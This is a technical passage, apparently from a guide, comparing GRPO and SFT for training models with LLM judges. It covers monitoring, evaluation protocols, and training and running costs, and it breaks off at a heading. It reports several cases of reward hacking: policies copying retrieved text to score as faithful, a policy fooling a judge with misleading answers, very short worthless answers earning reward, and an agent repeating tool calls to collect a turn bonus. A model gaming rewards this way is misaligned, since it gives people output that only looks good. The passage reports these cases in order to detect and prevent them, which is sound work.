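Most of these runs have no KL penalty. Yixin Liu and colleagues tried one and saw no benefit. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) and *Many Voices, One Reward* both used a weight of 0.001. The logs for *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* show a KL weight of 0.1, but the training objective never used it. This is a reason to check that a setting has an effect before drawing conclusions from it.

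### LoRA and full training under each method

Thinking Machines found that LoRA comes closer to matching full training in reinforcement learning than in SFT, and later work supports this. *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model by having it reflect on its own attempts, reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on competition mathematics using rank-128 LoRA and about a third of the memory. The paper cites a 13% gap between LoRA and full training after large-scale SFT. The gap can be small on smaller SFT datasets. In *AFA-LoRA* (2025), Llama-3-8B averaged 85.6% on eight commonsense tests after SFT with LoRA and 87.1% after full SFT.

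Refinements of LoRA that work for SFT may not work for GRPO. One such refinement gives a higher rank to the layers with the largest gradients. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested this with GRPO on a small Qwen model and school mathematics. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with equal ranks in every layer and the same total number of trained parameters. The layers mattered more equally under GRPO than they do in SFT. This is only one model and one task, but equal ranks are also simpler.

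Besides saving memory, LoRA lets GRPO software transfer only the small adapter after each step. Switching the adapter off also restores the starting model, so measuring the KL divergence requires no second copy of it.

### What to watch

In SFT, a falling loss shows that the model fits its examples better. GRPO's loss shows very little, because the advantages in each group add up to zero and the loss stays close to zero whether or not the answers improve. The average reward is more useful, but reward hacking raises it too. The shop should therefore log several other measurements at every step:

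| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups have equal rewards | Prompts are too easy or too hard | Replace solved prompts; retest unsolved ones later |
| Rewards differ by no more than the judge's own noise | The judge can't distinguish the answers | Improve the rubric or average several scores |
| Answers keep growing without getting better | Length bias in the judge or the loss | Change the averaging or add a length penalty |
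| Answers suddenly become much shorter | A worthless kind of answer is earning rewards | Read the highest-scoring answers and fix the judge |
| More answers reach the token limit | Longer reasoning, repetition or failure to stop | Read the ends of these answers |
| Entropy falls quickly | Answers are turning into a template | Compare samples; return to an earlier checkpoint |
| KL divergence from the starting model jumps | Updates are too large, or hacking has begun | Lower the learning rate; read samples |
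| The two engines' probabilities move apart | Low precision, old parameters or a bug | Update the sampling engine more often; add a correction |
| The judge returns no valid score | Bad formatting, a timeout or a prompt that is too long | Try again; leave the answer out if that fails |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

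Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens have a probability of 50% each, and 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Some decline is normal, because training makes the policy more certain. In Minglai Yang and colleagues' runs with a fixed rubric, however, the policy came to write low-entropy answers that all followed a template. Dropping rubric criteria at random preserved more variety.

A run that speeds up for no obvious reason is worth checking, because a sudden drop in answer length can shorten training time. Lyu and colleagues' runs usually took between 5.5 and 7 hours, but one finished in 2.7 hours because the model had begun to give mostly worthless, very short answers.

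Even a low rate of judge failures can harm training. If 5% of the judge's calls fail, about 34% of groups of eight replies contain at least one failure. If the software records a failure as a score of 0 and the other seven replies each get 7, the reply with the failed call gets an advantage of −2.47, however good it is. The software should record a failure as a missing value instead.

In mathematics and coding, *Rufus-Air* updated the model only on answers that stayed below the token limit, as the DAPO team had done. As more answers reached the limit, less of each batch contributed to training, so *Rufus-Air* doubled the coding limit mid-run from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

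### A diagnosis: too many answers reach the limit

Chaudhry's experiment ran into this problem twice, with different causes. In the first trial runs of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the share of validation answers cut off at the limit rose to 36%, compared with 4.3% of the untrained model's test answers. The training had left out the special token that ends an answer, so the model had learned to write solutions but not to stop, and a higher limit would not have fixed this. Chaudhry restarted all the trial runs with the token included, and the finished models reached the limit on only 2–3% of test problems.

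After GRPO on the mixed prompts, 8.7% of test answers reached the length limit. Chaudhry inspected answers that had been cut off and found no final result in them, so the model was still working on the problem. Doubling the limit for testing helped in this case, increasing GRPO's lead.

The shop can tell these cases apart by reading the ends of about twenty cut-off replies. If the text continues after a complete reply, the model isn't stopping properly, and the shop should check the end token in the SFT data and the sampling settings. If the reply is sensible but unfinished, the limit may be too low. Repetitive text suggests that training has damaged the policy, in which case returning to an earlier checkpoint is better than raising the limit.

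### Open-source trainers in late 2026

Hugging Face's TRL is a reasonable choice for a first run on one GPU. Chaudhry used version 1.13.0, and Lyu and colleagues used version 1.15.0 in a paper published about a month later. Because TRL changes this quickly, the shop should record the version and every setting of a run, including the defaults.

verl suits larger systems. Yixin Liu and colleagues ran it on 32 GPUs, and Red Hat's software uses it for training across several machines, while using ART on a single GPU. ART is designed for agents. The agent's own code can run on a laptop while a separate server does the sampling and training, and the project's examples now include Qwen3.6-27B. AReaL specialises in asynchronous training.

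TIS is now common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it in verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, SkyRL, OAT and Open Instruct. Score centering is newer, and in a December 2026 lecture Lambert names two adopters, StableReinforce from the training service Tinker and the model Ripple-65B. The sampling engines vLLM and SGLang can already supply the token probabilities that score centering needs, so other trainers could add it without changing the engine.

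## Testing whether judged training made the answers better

Suppose the shop's training run has finished, and its judge now scores the replies 8.4 out of 10 on average, up from 6.1. This shows that the policy has learned what the judge rewards. To find out whether customers are getting better replies, the shop needs a comparison in which the judge's biases, chance or longer replies alone couldn't explain an improvement.

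### What the trained model has to beat

Most published comparisons are between the trained model and the same model before training. The original model often had a short prompt, while the trained one had hundreds of steps to learn what the judge rewards. If the judge rewards an apology and a date for the next message, the original model's prompt should ask for both, and the shop should improve that prompt using the training data. RULER's lead over o3 was in doubt for the same reason, since o3's prompt may have been weak.

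SFT should be tuned as carefully as GRPO, including a search over learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. One SFT version should train on the model's own answers that the judge scored highest. Because this version uses the same judge as GRPO, any lead GRPO still has comes from the training method rather than the judge's information.

The test prompts must be new to the model, and the checkpoint should be chosen using a separate set. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, divided the 5,000 conversations of HealthBench into 2,000 for training, 500 for choosing the checkpoint and 2,500 for the final test. The sets can also be split by date. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took some of their test questions from preprints that appeared after the models they studied were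 released. The shop could test on messages from the month after its training data ends.

### Chance and repeated runs

If people prefer the trained model's reply in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result might be a draw. With 400 comparisons it runs from 55% to 65%. But that interval covers only the choice of prompts. A second training run with another random seed would produce a different policy, so the full standard error is roughly

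$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate, $n$ the number of prompts, $R$ the number of training runs and $\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}$ the standard deviation of the win rate between runs. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}$ is 3 points, one run tested on 400 prompts has a standard error of 3.9 points, and three runs have one of 3.0. With a single run, no number of test prompts can bring it below 3. Many published intervals include only the second term.

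### Length and layout

A judge may prefer the new replies because they are longer or have more headings. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured the biases of five judge models. Style bias, mostly a preference for Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where 0 means no preference. Position bias, a preference based on the order of the answers, was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. So a trainer can't correct for length without measuring that judge's length bias.

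One way to do this is to fit a curve to the comparisons:

$$P(\text{new reply wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ the S-shaped function from the formula for human preferences. Suppose $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.5 for every ten words, and the new replies are ten words longer. The expected win rate is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, but at equal length it is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%. A longer reply may also be better because it contains something the customer needs, so it is best to report both figures. Goel and colleagues avoided most of the problem by penalising any plan over 750 words during training. For layout, the shop can strip the Markdown from both replies before anyone compares them.

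Some changes in style don't affect a judge's score. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training with an LLM judge and a rubric raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's rubric score for writing from 2.8 to 8.2. Adding programs that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and semicolon use brought those features closer to human writing, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The paper also found that ordinary judges scored expert human writing too low relative to fluent model prose, so a policy could outscore the experts with such a judge and still write worse than they do.

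### Measures that training never used

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that an LLM judge is useful inside a system but unreliable as a test of it, because the system can learn to satisfy the judge. Medical work often has this weakness. For example, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* used gpt-oss-120b both to train the policy and to evaluate it.

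A judge from another developer is the cheapest alternative, but a trick that fools one judge may fool both, as happened with Yixin Liu and colleagues' Llama policy. Tests with known answers are harder to game, but they cover only part of an open-ended task. Yike Wang and colleagues trained on real chat prompts and then tested on mathematics, science questions and precise instructions. Such tests can show whether training damaged other skills, but not whether the chat replies improved. To find that out, people have to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. To check facts, they can also list what a correct answer must contain, which the shop could take from its order records.

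### PrefBERT: what people made of the answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared GRPO with SFT on long answers and had people rate the results. Their reward came from PrefBERT, a scorer with only 150 million parameters that is closer to a small reward model than to a prompted judge. It takes a reference answer and a new answer and predicts a rating from 1 to 5 for the new one.

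The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the roughly 29,500 training prompts included questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. SFT trained on the reference answers. Other GRPO runs took their reward from word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) or from a 3-billion-parameter reward model that needs no reference. GPT-4 rated the answers to about 3,300 test prompts, and four of the researchers rated the answers to 150 of them without seeing the model names. The table shows the 3B results, where a good answer is one rated at least 4 out of 5.

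| Training | Good according to GPT-4 (%) | Good according to people (%) | Average words | Answers with Markdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 38 | 194 | 29 |
| SFT on the references | 14 | 13 | 146 | 16 |
| GRPO, word overlap | 41 | 42 | 182 | 22 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 71 | 51 | 258 | 81 |
| GRPO, 3B reward model | 72 | 32 | 710 | 67 |

GPT-4 rated the last two policies about equally. Human raters ranked the one trained with the 3B reward model below the original model because its answers were far too long. Without the human ratings, that policy would have looked like the best one.

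The gain from PrefBERT is less certain than it looks in the table. With 150 prompts, the 13-point rise in human ratings has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The overall human figure must also contain an error, because 51% is lower than the policy's score on each of the three datasets (60%, 55% and 55%). If the dataset scores are right, the gain is larger than 13 points. The raters liked the structured layout, so some of the improvement may come from formatting.

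The lead over SFT is much larger than the margin of error, but SFT was a weak baseline here because it made the model worse. Li and colleagues partly blame the casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit answers the model was trained to imitate. GRPO with PrefBERT used the same answers only as references for scoring, so the policy didn't have to copy their tone. The result supports using a judge when the available examples are poor, but it doesn't show that GRPO would beat SFT on good ones.

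### A 93.8% win rate over the starting model

Fireworks AI's *Using Model-as-a-Judge for Reward in Reinforcement Fine Tuning* describes training Qwen2.5 32B for eight passes over creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, with Qwen3 235B comparing pairs of rollouts. GPT-4.1 then preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 93.8% of the time, with an interval from 91.0% to 96.4%.

Testing with another developer's judge was a good choice. But the post gives no comparison with a better prompt or with SFT, no human ratings and no correction for length. It describes splitting the prompts into training and test sets but doesn't state whether the 93.8% comes only from the test set. It also calls the starting model a "base model". If this means a model with only pretraining, a modest round of SFT would probably have beaten it easily too.

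Yixin Liu and colleagues' policy fooled the same judge, GPT-4.1, with misleading answers on this same writing test. Nothing suggests that the Fireworks model learned to do this, but a high win rate can't rule it out. Fireworks sells the training service that the post demonstrates. The win rate is good evidence that judged training greatly changed the writing in a way that GPT-4.1 rates higher, but weak evidence of what readers would think of it.

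### Rubric training compared with SFT

Three comparisons with SFT have stronger tests. Goel and colleagues trained models to write research plans. Other models extracted the research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen Qwen3 model judged the plans during training. Bablani and colleagues, at Apple, used HealthBench's medical conversations and the rubrics physicians wrote for them. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with known answers, and ran GRPO with three seeds.

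| Work and policy | Measure | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | GRPO with a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Criteria met, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 29.7 |
| Bablani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench, scored by GPT-4.1 | 16.9 | 13.6 or 16.9 | 19.3 |
| *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Phi-3-mini | Correct exam answers | – | 68.0 | 66.7 |

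GRPO's lead is largest for research plans. SFT made the model worse, even though the researchers searched over SFT settings and the reference plans it imitated met 24.1% of the criteria, twice as many as the model's own plans. The model picked up superficial habits, such as the references' usual first word, and began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. However, the researchers chose the SFT checkpoint by validation loss, which is a poor guide to the quality of whole answers. Claude Sonnet 4 also wasn't completely independent, because it had helped select the training data and had guided development.

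Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from their final 30-billion-parameter model with plans from the original model. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time (± 5.3 points). All three preferred it for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2. The trained model's plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original's. The experts found the trained model's plans sounder but harder to carry out, and preferred them for feasibility only 36.4% of the time.

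This is the best evidence here that judged training can improve open-ended work, because the experts took no part in training. It doesn't show how much of the gain required training. The judge applied the same seven general guidelines to every plan, so it would have been useful to test a prompt listing them as a third option. A majority vote of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts (kappa of 0.30), so those models couldn't have replaced the experts.

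The medical results are less encouraging. In Bablani and colleagues' work, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.4 points, left Qwen2.5-14B's unchanged and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 14.1% to 11.6%. GPT-4.1 gave both the rewards and the test scores, which should have favored GRPO, so a mismatch between judges can't explain the small gains. However, the researchers trained each configuration only once and treated differences under 1 point as noise. GRPO's lead over SFT was much larger in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, where the training judge was also the grader.

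Bablani and colleagues got better results from the same rubrics with a form of on-policy distillation. The student model answers without seeing the rubric, and then a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the rubric in its instructions, scores each token. This needs one rollout per prompt instead of eight and no judge during training. It scored 20.3% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, only slightly above GRPO, and up to 21.3% on Llama. On a separate set of research questions it scored 66.6%, compared with 57.6% for GRPO. This method is probably worth trying too before concluding that GRPO is the best use of good rubrics.

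On MedQA, GRPO with only the judge's reward did slightly worse than SFT. Adding a reward for overlap in medical concepts raised GRPO's score to 70.0%, 2 points above SFT. The three seeds differed by only about half a point, but an interval computed over the test questions runs from 3 points worse than SFT to 7 points better, so the test doesn't show which method is better. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO collapsed in every configuration, while SFT reached 77.5%.

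Other medical work adds partial checks. *ARES* (2026) reports that GRPO with rubrics scored 6.4 points higher on HealthBench than next-token training on the underlying documents, but such training is a weaker baseline than SFT on good answers. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, the developers scored the same outputs with different graders and compared 200 of the training judge's verdicts with human labels. They acknowledge that these checks don't fully rule out bias in the reward.

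### Retrieval: copied text that looks faithful

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. Developers often test such systems with judges that have no reference answer. One common measure is faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements in the answer that the passages support}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the software retrieves the courier's notice about a strike. A reply that copies the notice word for word gets a faithfulness score of 1, even if it doesn't answer the question.

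Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, tested what happens when training rewards this kind of quality. The rewards came from lexical measures, which compare words and need little compute, rather than from a judge. These measures stood in for the criteria that the judges score. With both GRPO and GDPO, policies learned to copy the retrieved text.

Nagori tested the policies on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, and counted only answers that the policy stated itself. Policies trained with the system's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Guessing among the three answers would give about 0.33, so many of the copied outputs presumably contained no answer. A judge without reference answers would still rate them as highly faithful. Across twelve retrained policies, the correlation between copying and accuracy was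 −0.74, but with so few policies the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −0.3 to −0.9.

The judge's average also hid part of the problem because it left out answers that received no score. RAGAS, a popular testing tool, returned no faithfulness score for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. If 35% of answers have no score and the rest average 0.95, the reported average is 0.95, but it would be 0.62 if the missing scores counted as zero.

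A format penalty, an obvious remedy for copying, made it worse. Nagori varied the penalty and a cleaning step independently, with six matched seeds. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty, which reached its maximum during training, and 0.27 with cleaning alone. Copying also appeared in three model families, on a general-knowledge benchmark and under every tested weighting that rewarded overlap with the passages. It occurred every time with papers published after the models' training data ended, so the policies weren't reproducing memorised text.

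Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer. If the policy stated its answer first, the copying only added useless text after it. Some policies repeated the question inside a tag, which also games the judges but did not lower accuracy.

Nagori's rewards were lexical, so the audit alone doesn't show that rewards from a judge would have the same effect. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) used a reward closer to a judge's, from a checker that tests whether the source supports each sentence. GRPO raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's reward from 87.1 to 98.9, but the model's answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the rate at which they matched the known short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A penalty for copying reduced copying but lowered that rate further, to 20.2%. A faithfulness reward doesn't measure completeness, so a policy can raise it by writing very little.

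Judged training doesn't have to lower accuracy. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that its learned rubric reward gave higher PubMedQA accuracy than GRPO with a fixed judge, by 6.0 points for Qwen3-4B, 6.8 for Qwen3-8B and 20.4 for Gemma-e2b. The shop can't know whether accuracy will rise or fall, so it needs some questions with known answers in its test set.

### A protocol for any claimed gain

Anyone who reads about a gain from judged training, or has just measured one, can go through these questions in order:

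| Question | What may explain the gain if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the original model get an equally careful prompt? | Instructions that a prompt could have supplied |
| 2. Did SFT get good examples and a search over settings? | A weak rival |
| 3. Were the test prompts new, and did other prompts decide the checkpoint? | Memorised prompts or a lucky checkpoint |
| 4. Are there at least three training runs, with an interval that excludes zero gain? | Chance |
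| 5. Does the gain remain at equal length and without Markdown? | Padding and layout |
| 6. Do blinded people, known answers or an unrelated judge confirm it? | Reward hacking |
| 7. Does every answer have a score? | Bad answers missing from the average |

If the developer has published sample answers, a reader can answer the fifth and sixth questions in an afternoon. The reader can count the words, remove the Markdown, hide the model names and pick the better answer in each of 50 pairs. If the reader prefers the trained model in 35 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 57% to 83%, which is reasonable evidence of a gain. If the reader prefers it in only 28, the interval is 42% to 70%, and it would take several hundred more pairs to tell a small gain from none.

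## Training cost, running cost and latency

The shop pays for training each time it trains the model, then pays to run the model for every customer. Training costs more with GRPO than with SFT, but GRPO can lower the running cost if it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one, or trains an agent to finish in fewer steps. Whether the shop saves money overall depends mostly on how many replies it needs.

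### Why a prompt costs more in GRPO than in SFT

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training on a token takes about six. SFT trains on one answer per prompt, so it needs about 6 operations per parameter for each token of the answer. GRPO with eight answers per prompt needs about 2 to sample each answer, usually another 2 to recompute the token probabilities, and 6 to train, which adds up to 80 across the eight answers. If all answers have the same length, GRPO therefore takes about 13 times as much arithmetic as SFT each time it uses a prompt, not counting the computation for the prompt itself or the judge.

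The time difference is often even larger because sampling is slow. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a code-search agent on eight H100 GPUs and needed six of them for sampling. GRPO may also use the same prompt many times, as it did in Chaudhry's counting experiment.

Yixin Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with both methods, so the GPU time can be compared fairly directly. One pass of SFT took about 10 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, and these judges needed two or three passes. A hundred steps of GRPO took about 20 hours on 32 GPUs, or 640 GPU-hours, and the best results came after 100 to 200 steps. GRPO therefore used roughly 3 to 8 times as much GPU time as SFT, even though a simple formula computed the reward.

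Training one policy with an LLM judge for 1,200 steps took 64 A100s about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours. Half of those GPUs only ran the judge. At an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $11,500. Small models can also take days to train when their answers are long. *RPO* (2026) reports 77 hours of GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged about 2,700 tokens, and 85 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged about 2,500.

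### Reinforcement learning in the largest open models

For developers of large models, reinforcement learning has gone from a small addition to pretraining to the bigger expense. Lambert compares the GPU-hours for three open-weight models:

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
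| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 400% |

The last ratio is the least certain, because Thinking Machines published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. Counting GPU-hours also overstates reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because GPUs do less work per hour while sampling. This effect is far too small to explain the change since DeepSeek-R1.

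A company that fine-tunes one of these models doesn't pay for any of this. In a tutorial by OpenPipe, SFT followed by GRPO turns Qwen2.5-14B into a research agent in 30 hours, for about $350.

### The judge's bill

When the judge is a hosted model, its cost is easy to calculate in advance. If training needs $N$ verdicts, and each takes $t_{\mathrm{in}}$ input tokens and $t_{\mathrm{out}}$ output tokens at prices of $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ per million, the bill is

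$$C_{\mathrm{judge}} = \frac{N\,(t_{\mathrm{in}}\,p_{\mathrm{in}} + t_{\mathrm{out}}\,p_{\mathrm{out}})}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A run with 300 steps, 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt needs 76,800 verdicts from the judge. If each verdict takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the judge reads 153.6 million tokens and writes 15.4 million. Minglai Yang and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. At these prices, judging the run would cost about $32 with GPT-4o-mini and $691 with Claude.

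The judging format can affect the cost as much as the choice of judge does. In the table, 300 of the 2,000 input tokens are assumed to be the reply, and the rest are assumed to be the instructions, rubric, customer message and order record.

| Judging format | Calls | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight replies in one call | 9,600 | $15 | $348 |
| One call per reply | 76,800 | $32 | $691 |
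| One call per reply, with 1,000 tokens of output | 76,800 | $69 | $1,613 |
| Every pair of replies, compared once | 268,800 | $125 | $2,661 |
| Ten calls per reply, with 20 tokens of output each | 768,000 | $240 | $4,838 |

Scoring ten criteria in separate calls is expensive because the judge processes the same 2,000 tokens ten times, unless its server reuses the computation. Judging an agent is also expensive, since the judge may have to process a long record of searches and results. At 20,000 input tokens per verdict, even GPT-4o-mini would cost about $240.

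*Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) gives realistic figures for a small run: about $10 per GRPO run for GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and about $30 per subject for another model to generate the training data. The fees for a weak judge are therefore unlikely to matter much, but a strong judge can easily cost more than the GPUs, so it makes sense to test cheaper judges first.

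### The ART-E email agent

GRPO lowered the cost of OpenPipe's ART-E, an agent that answers questions from a person's email, such as when a colleague plans to move to Portland. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes how Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, learned to do this better than OpenAI's o3.

The emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a fraud. About 500,000 of its messages became public during the court case. A language model read them in batches and wrote questions with reference answers. The model also rated how realistic each question was, which helped the team remove unrealistic ones, according to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025). About 4,000 questions remained. The training questions covered 20 inboxes and the test questions eight others, each with at least 5,000 emails.

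The agent had three tools. The first searched emails by keyword and date and returned up to ten results with short extracts, the second opened an email, and the third submitted an answer with its sources. The agent could take at most ten steps.

An LLM judge compared the answer with the reference and decided whether it was correct. OpenPipe added several smaller terms to this reward:

- A small bonus for using fewer turns worked well. The agent averaged more than six turns early in training, but by the end it used almost one turn fewer than o3.
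- A wrong answer got a much lower reward than "I don't know". The trained agent made up answers less often than o3 and the other prompted models.
- Partial credit for finding or opening the right email didn't speed up training, probably because the agent already answered enough questions correctly to learn from the final result.
- In an early experiment, partial credit for taking more turns was meant to encourage exploration. The agent instead repeated its last tool call until it reached the limit.

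The bonus for fewer turns could be small because GRPO scores each run relative to the other runs for the same question. When all the runs are correct, they differ only in the bonus, so GRPO favors those with the fewest turns. When some runs are wrong, the difference in correctness outweighs the bonus.

Each training step used 12 questions, with four attempts at each. The final training run took less than a day on one H100 and cost about $80. ZenML reports that the team ran 15 training jobs while looking for good settings. If they all cost as much as the last one, the total was about $1,200. The project also took about a week of work by an engineer with experience in reinforcement learning, which probably cost several times as much as the GPUs.

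| Model | Correct answers | Cost of 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90% | $55 |
| o4-mini | – | $8 |
| ART-E | 96% | about $0.80 |

Corbitt says only that ART-E costs roughly a tenth as much to run as o4-mini and that its latency is significantly better. Learnopoly's *Learning strengthening for messaging agents* gives more exact figures, putting ART-E at a fifth of o3's latency and a sixty-fourth of its cost. The cost ratio is consistent with Corbitt's talk, since o3's $55 divided by 64 is $0.86. But the Learnopoly page is a repost of uncertain origin, and its accuracy figure doesn't match Corbitt's, so its latency claim needs better evidence.

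OpenPipe sells training, and it compared its model with general models from 2025. A later test suggests that the lead in accuracy depended partly on which models were available then. In *Synthetic data is all you need for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data company Tonic.ai repeated the task with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, training it with GRPO on emails from an invented company. The model's accuracy on the Enron questions rose from 80.5% to 86.0%, compared with 85% for o3. The three best hosted models scored within 3 points of one another, so the test now hardly distinguishes between strong models.

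Tonic also found that telling the agents "You may take up to 10 turns" lowered some models' scores by up to 14 points. Removing this line helped o3 and o4-mini in particular. At its default setting, the judge added about 19% noise to its decisions. A lead of 1 point, or even 6, is therefore weak evidence that a trained model is better than a well-prompted one. Tonic sells synthetic data, so it had a commercial interest in the training succeeding. The saving in running cost is more convincing than the lead in accuracy because it comes mainly from the model's size.

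### Where lower latency comes from

An agent's response time is the sum of the time it spends on each turn:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_k + \frac{n_k}{v} + u_k\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of turns, $a_k$ the wait before the first token, $n_k$ the number of tokens the model writes, $v$ its speed in tokens per second and $u_k$ the time a tool takes. Suppose an agent needs six turns, and each consists of a 0.3-second wait, 100 tokens at 100 tokens per second and a 0.2-second search. It takes 9 seconds. Doubling the writing speed, halving the number of tokens or cutting the turns from six to four would each bring this down to 6 seconds. All three changes together would bring it down to 3.

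A smaller model generates text faster because the GPU has fewer parameters to read from memory and multiply for each token. Corbitt adds that small specialised models benefit from speculative decoding, in which an even smaller model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The predictions are right more often when the task is narrow. ART-E didn't use speculative decoding.

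Lasbordes and colleagues provide a clear measurement of fewer turns. Their agent, based on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, reads a bug report and finds the files that need changing. SFT taught it to imitate a larger model's searches, and GRPO followed with the reward

$$R = R_{\mathrm{task}}\,\big[1 - \min(0.08,\; 0.01 \times \max(0,\, T_{\mathrm{turns}} - 2))\big] + R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

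$R_{\mathrm{task}}$ measures how well the submitted files match the right ones, and $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is a penalty of 0.5 for not searching or not submitting an answer properly. The first two turns carry no penalty, and each further turn reduces the task reward by 1%, up to a total of 8%. An agent that submits the wrong files gains nothing by using fewer turns, because its task reward is zero.

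The agent used about 8.5 turns after SFT and 3.7 after GRPO with this penalty. Its score for finding the right files on Python projects rose from 55 to 67. GRPO without the penalty gave nearly the same accuracy on both of the paper's benchmarks but much longer searches, so the shorter searches came from the penalty.

The final agent took 1.92 seconds per bug report on a GPU and 20.2 seconds on a CPU. An otherwise matching agent, trained the same way but with only keyword search, took 2.15 and 36.1 seconds. The better search tool saved time because the model wrote less, although each search took longer. The model accounted for 53% of the agent's time on a GPU and 96% on a CPU, so cutting tokens helps most on slow hardware. Lasbordes and colleagues ran one search at a time, so waits would be longer on a busy production server.

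*KARL* (2026), a paper from Databricks, describes a larger example, a search agent based on the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air. Its training method differs from GRPO by reusing large batches of older rollouts. Training raised the model's average score on six kinds of search from 52.6 to 58.9. The trained model cost under $0.10 per question, less than the original because it needed fewer steps. When it made ten attempts in parallel and combined them, it matched Claude Opus 4.6's score at about 33% lower cost and 47% lower latency.

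Between the first and second rounds of training data, the agent's median number of steps fell from 50 to 20 on one kind of training question but rose from 4 to 6 on another, apparently because the agent explored more. The questions also changed between rounds, so these figures don't show the effect of training alone.

### When GRPO makes a model slower

A reward for quality alone does not penalize length, and longer reasoning often leads to more correct answers. Many judges and the original GRPO formula also have length biases that encourage longer answers. The policy that Li and colleagues trained with a 3-billion-parameter reward model wrote almost four times as much as the original model. At the same generation speed, its answers would take almost four times as long to generate and cost almost four times as much.

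A penalty for length or turns can prevent this, but it has to be small enough. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each turn subtracts 0.01, another search increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 1 percentage point. If each turn subtracts 0.1, the threshold rises to 10 points, and the agent will learn to stop too early on hard questions. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines used a more flexible version for its Inkling model. An instruction sets how much effort the model should spend, and the model learns to adjust the length of its answers through a per-token penalty during training. The shop could use such a setting to get short, fast replies to simple questions.

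Developers increasingly compete on how few tokens their models use per task. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection trained its model Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size. A buyer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model that has half the price per token but writes three times as many tokens costs 50% more.

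### What SFT alone can save

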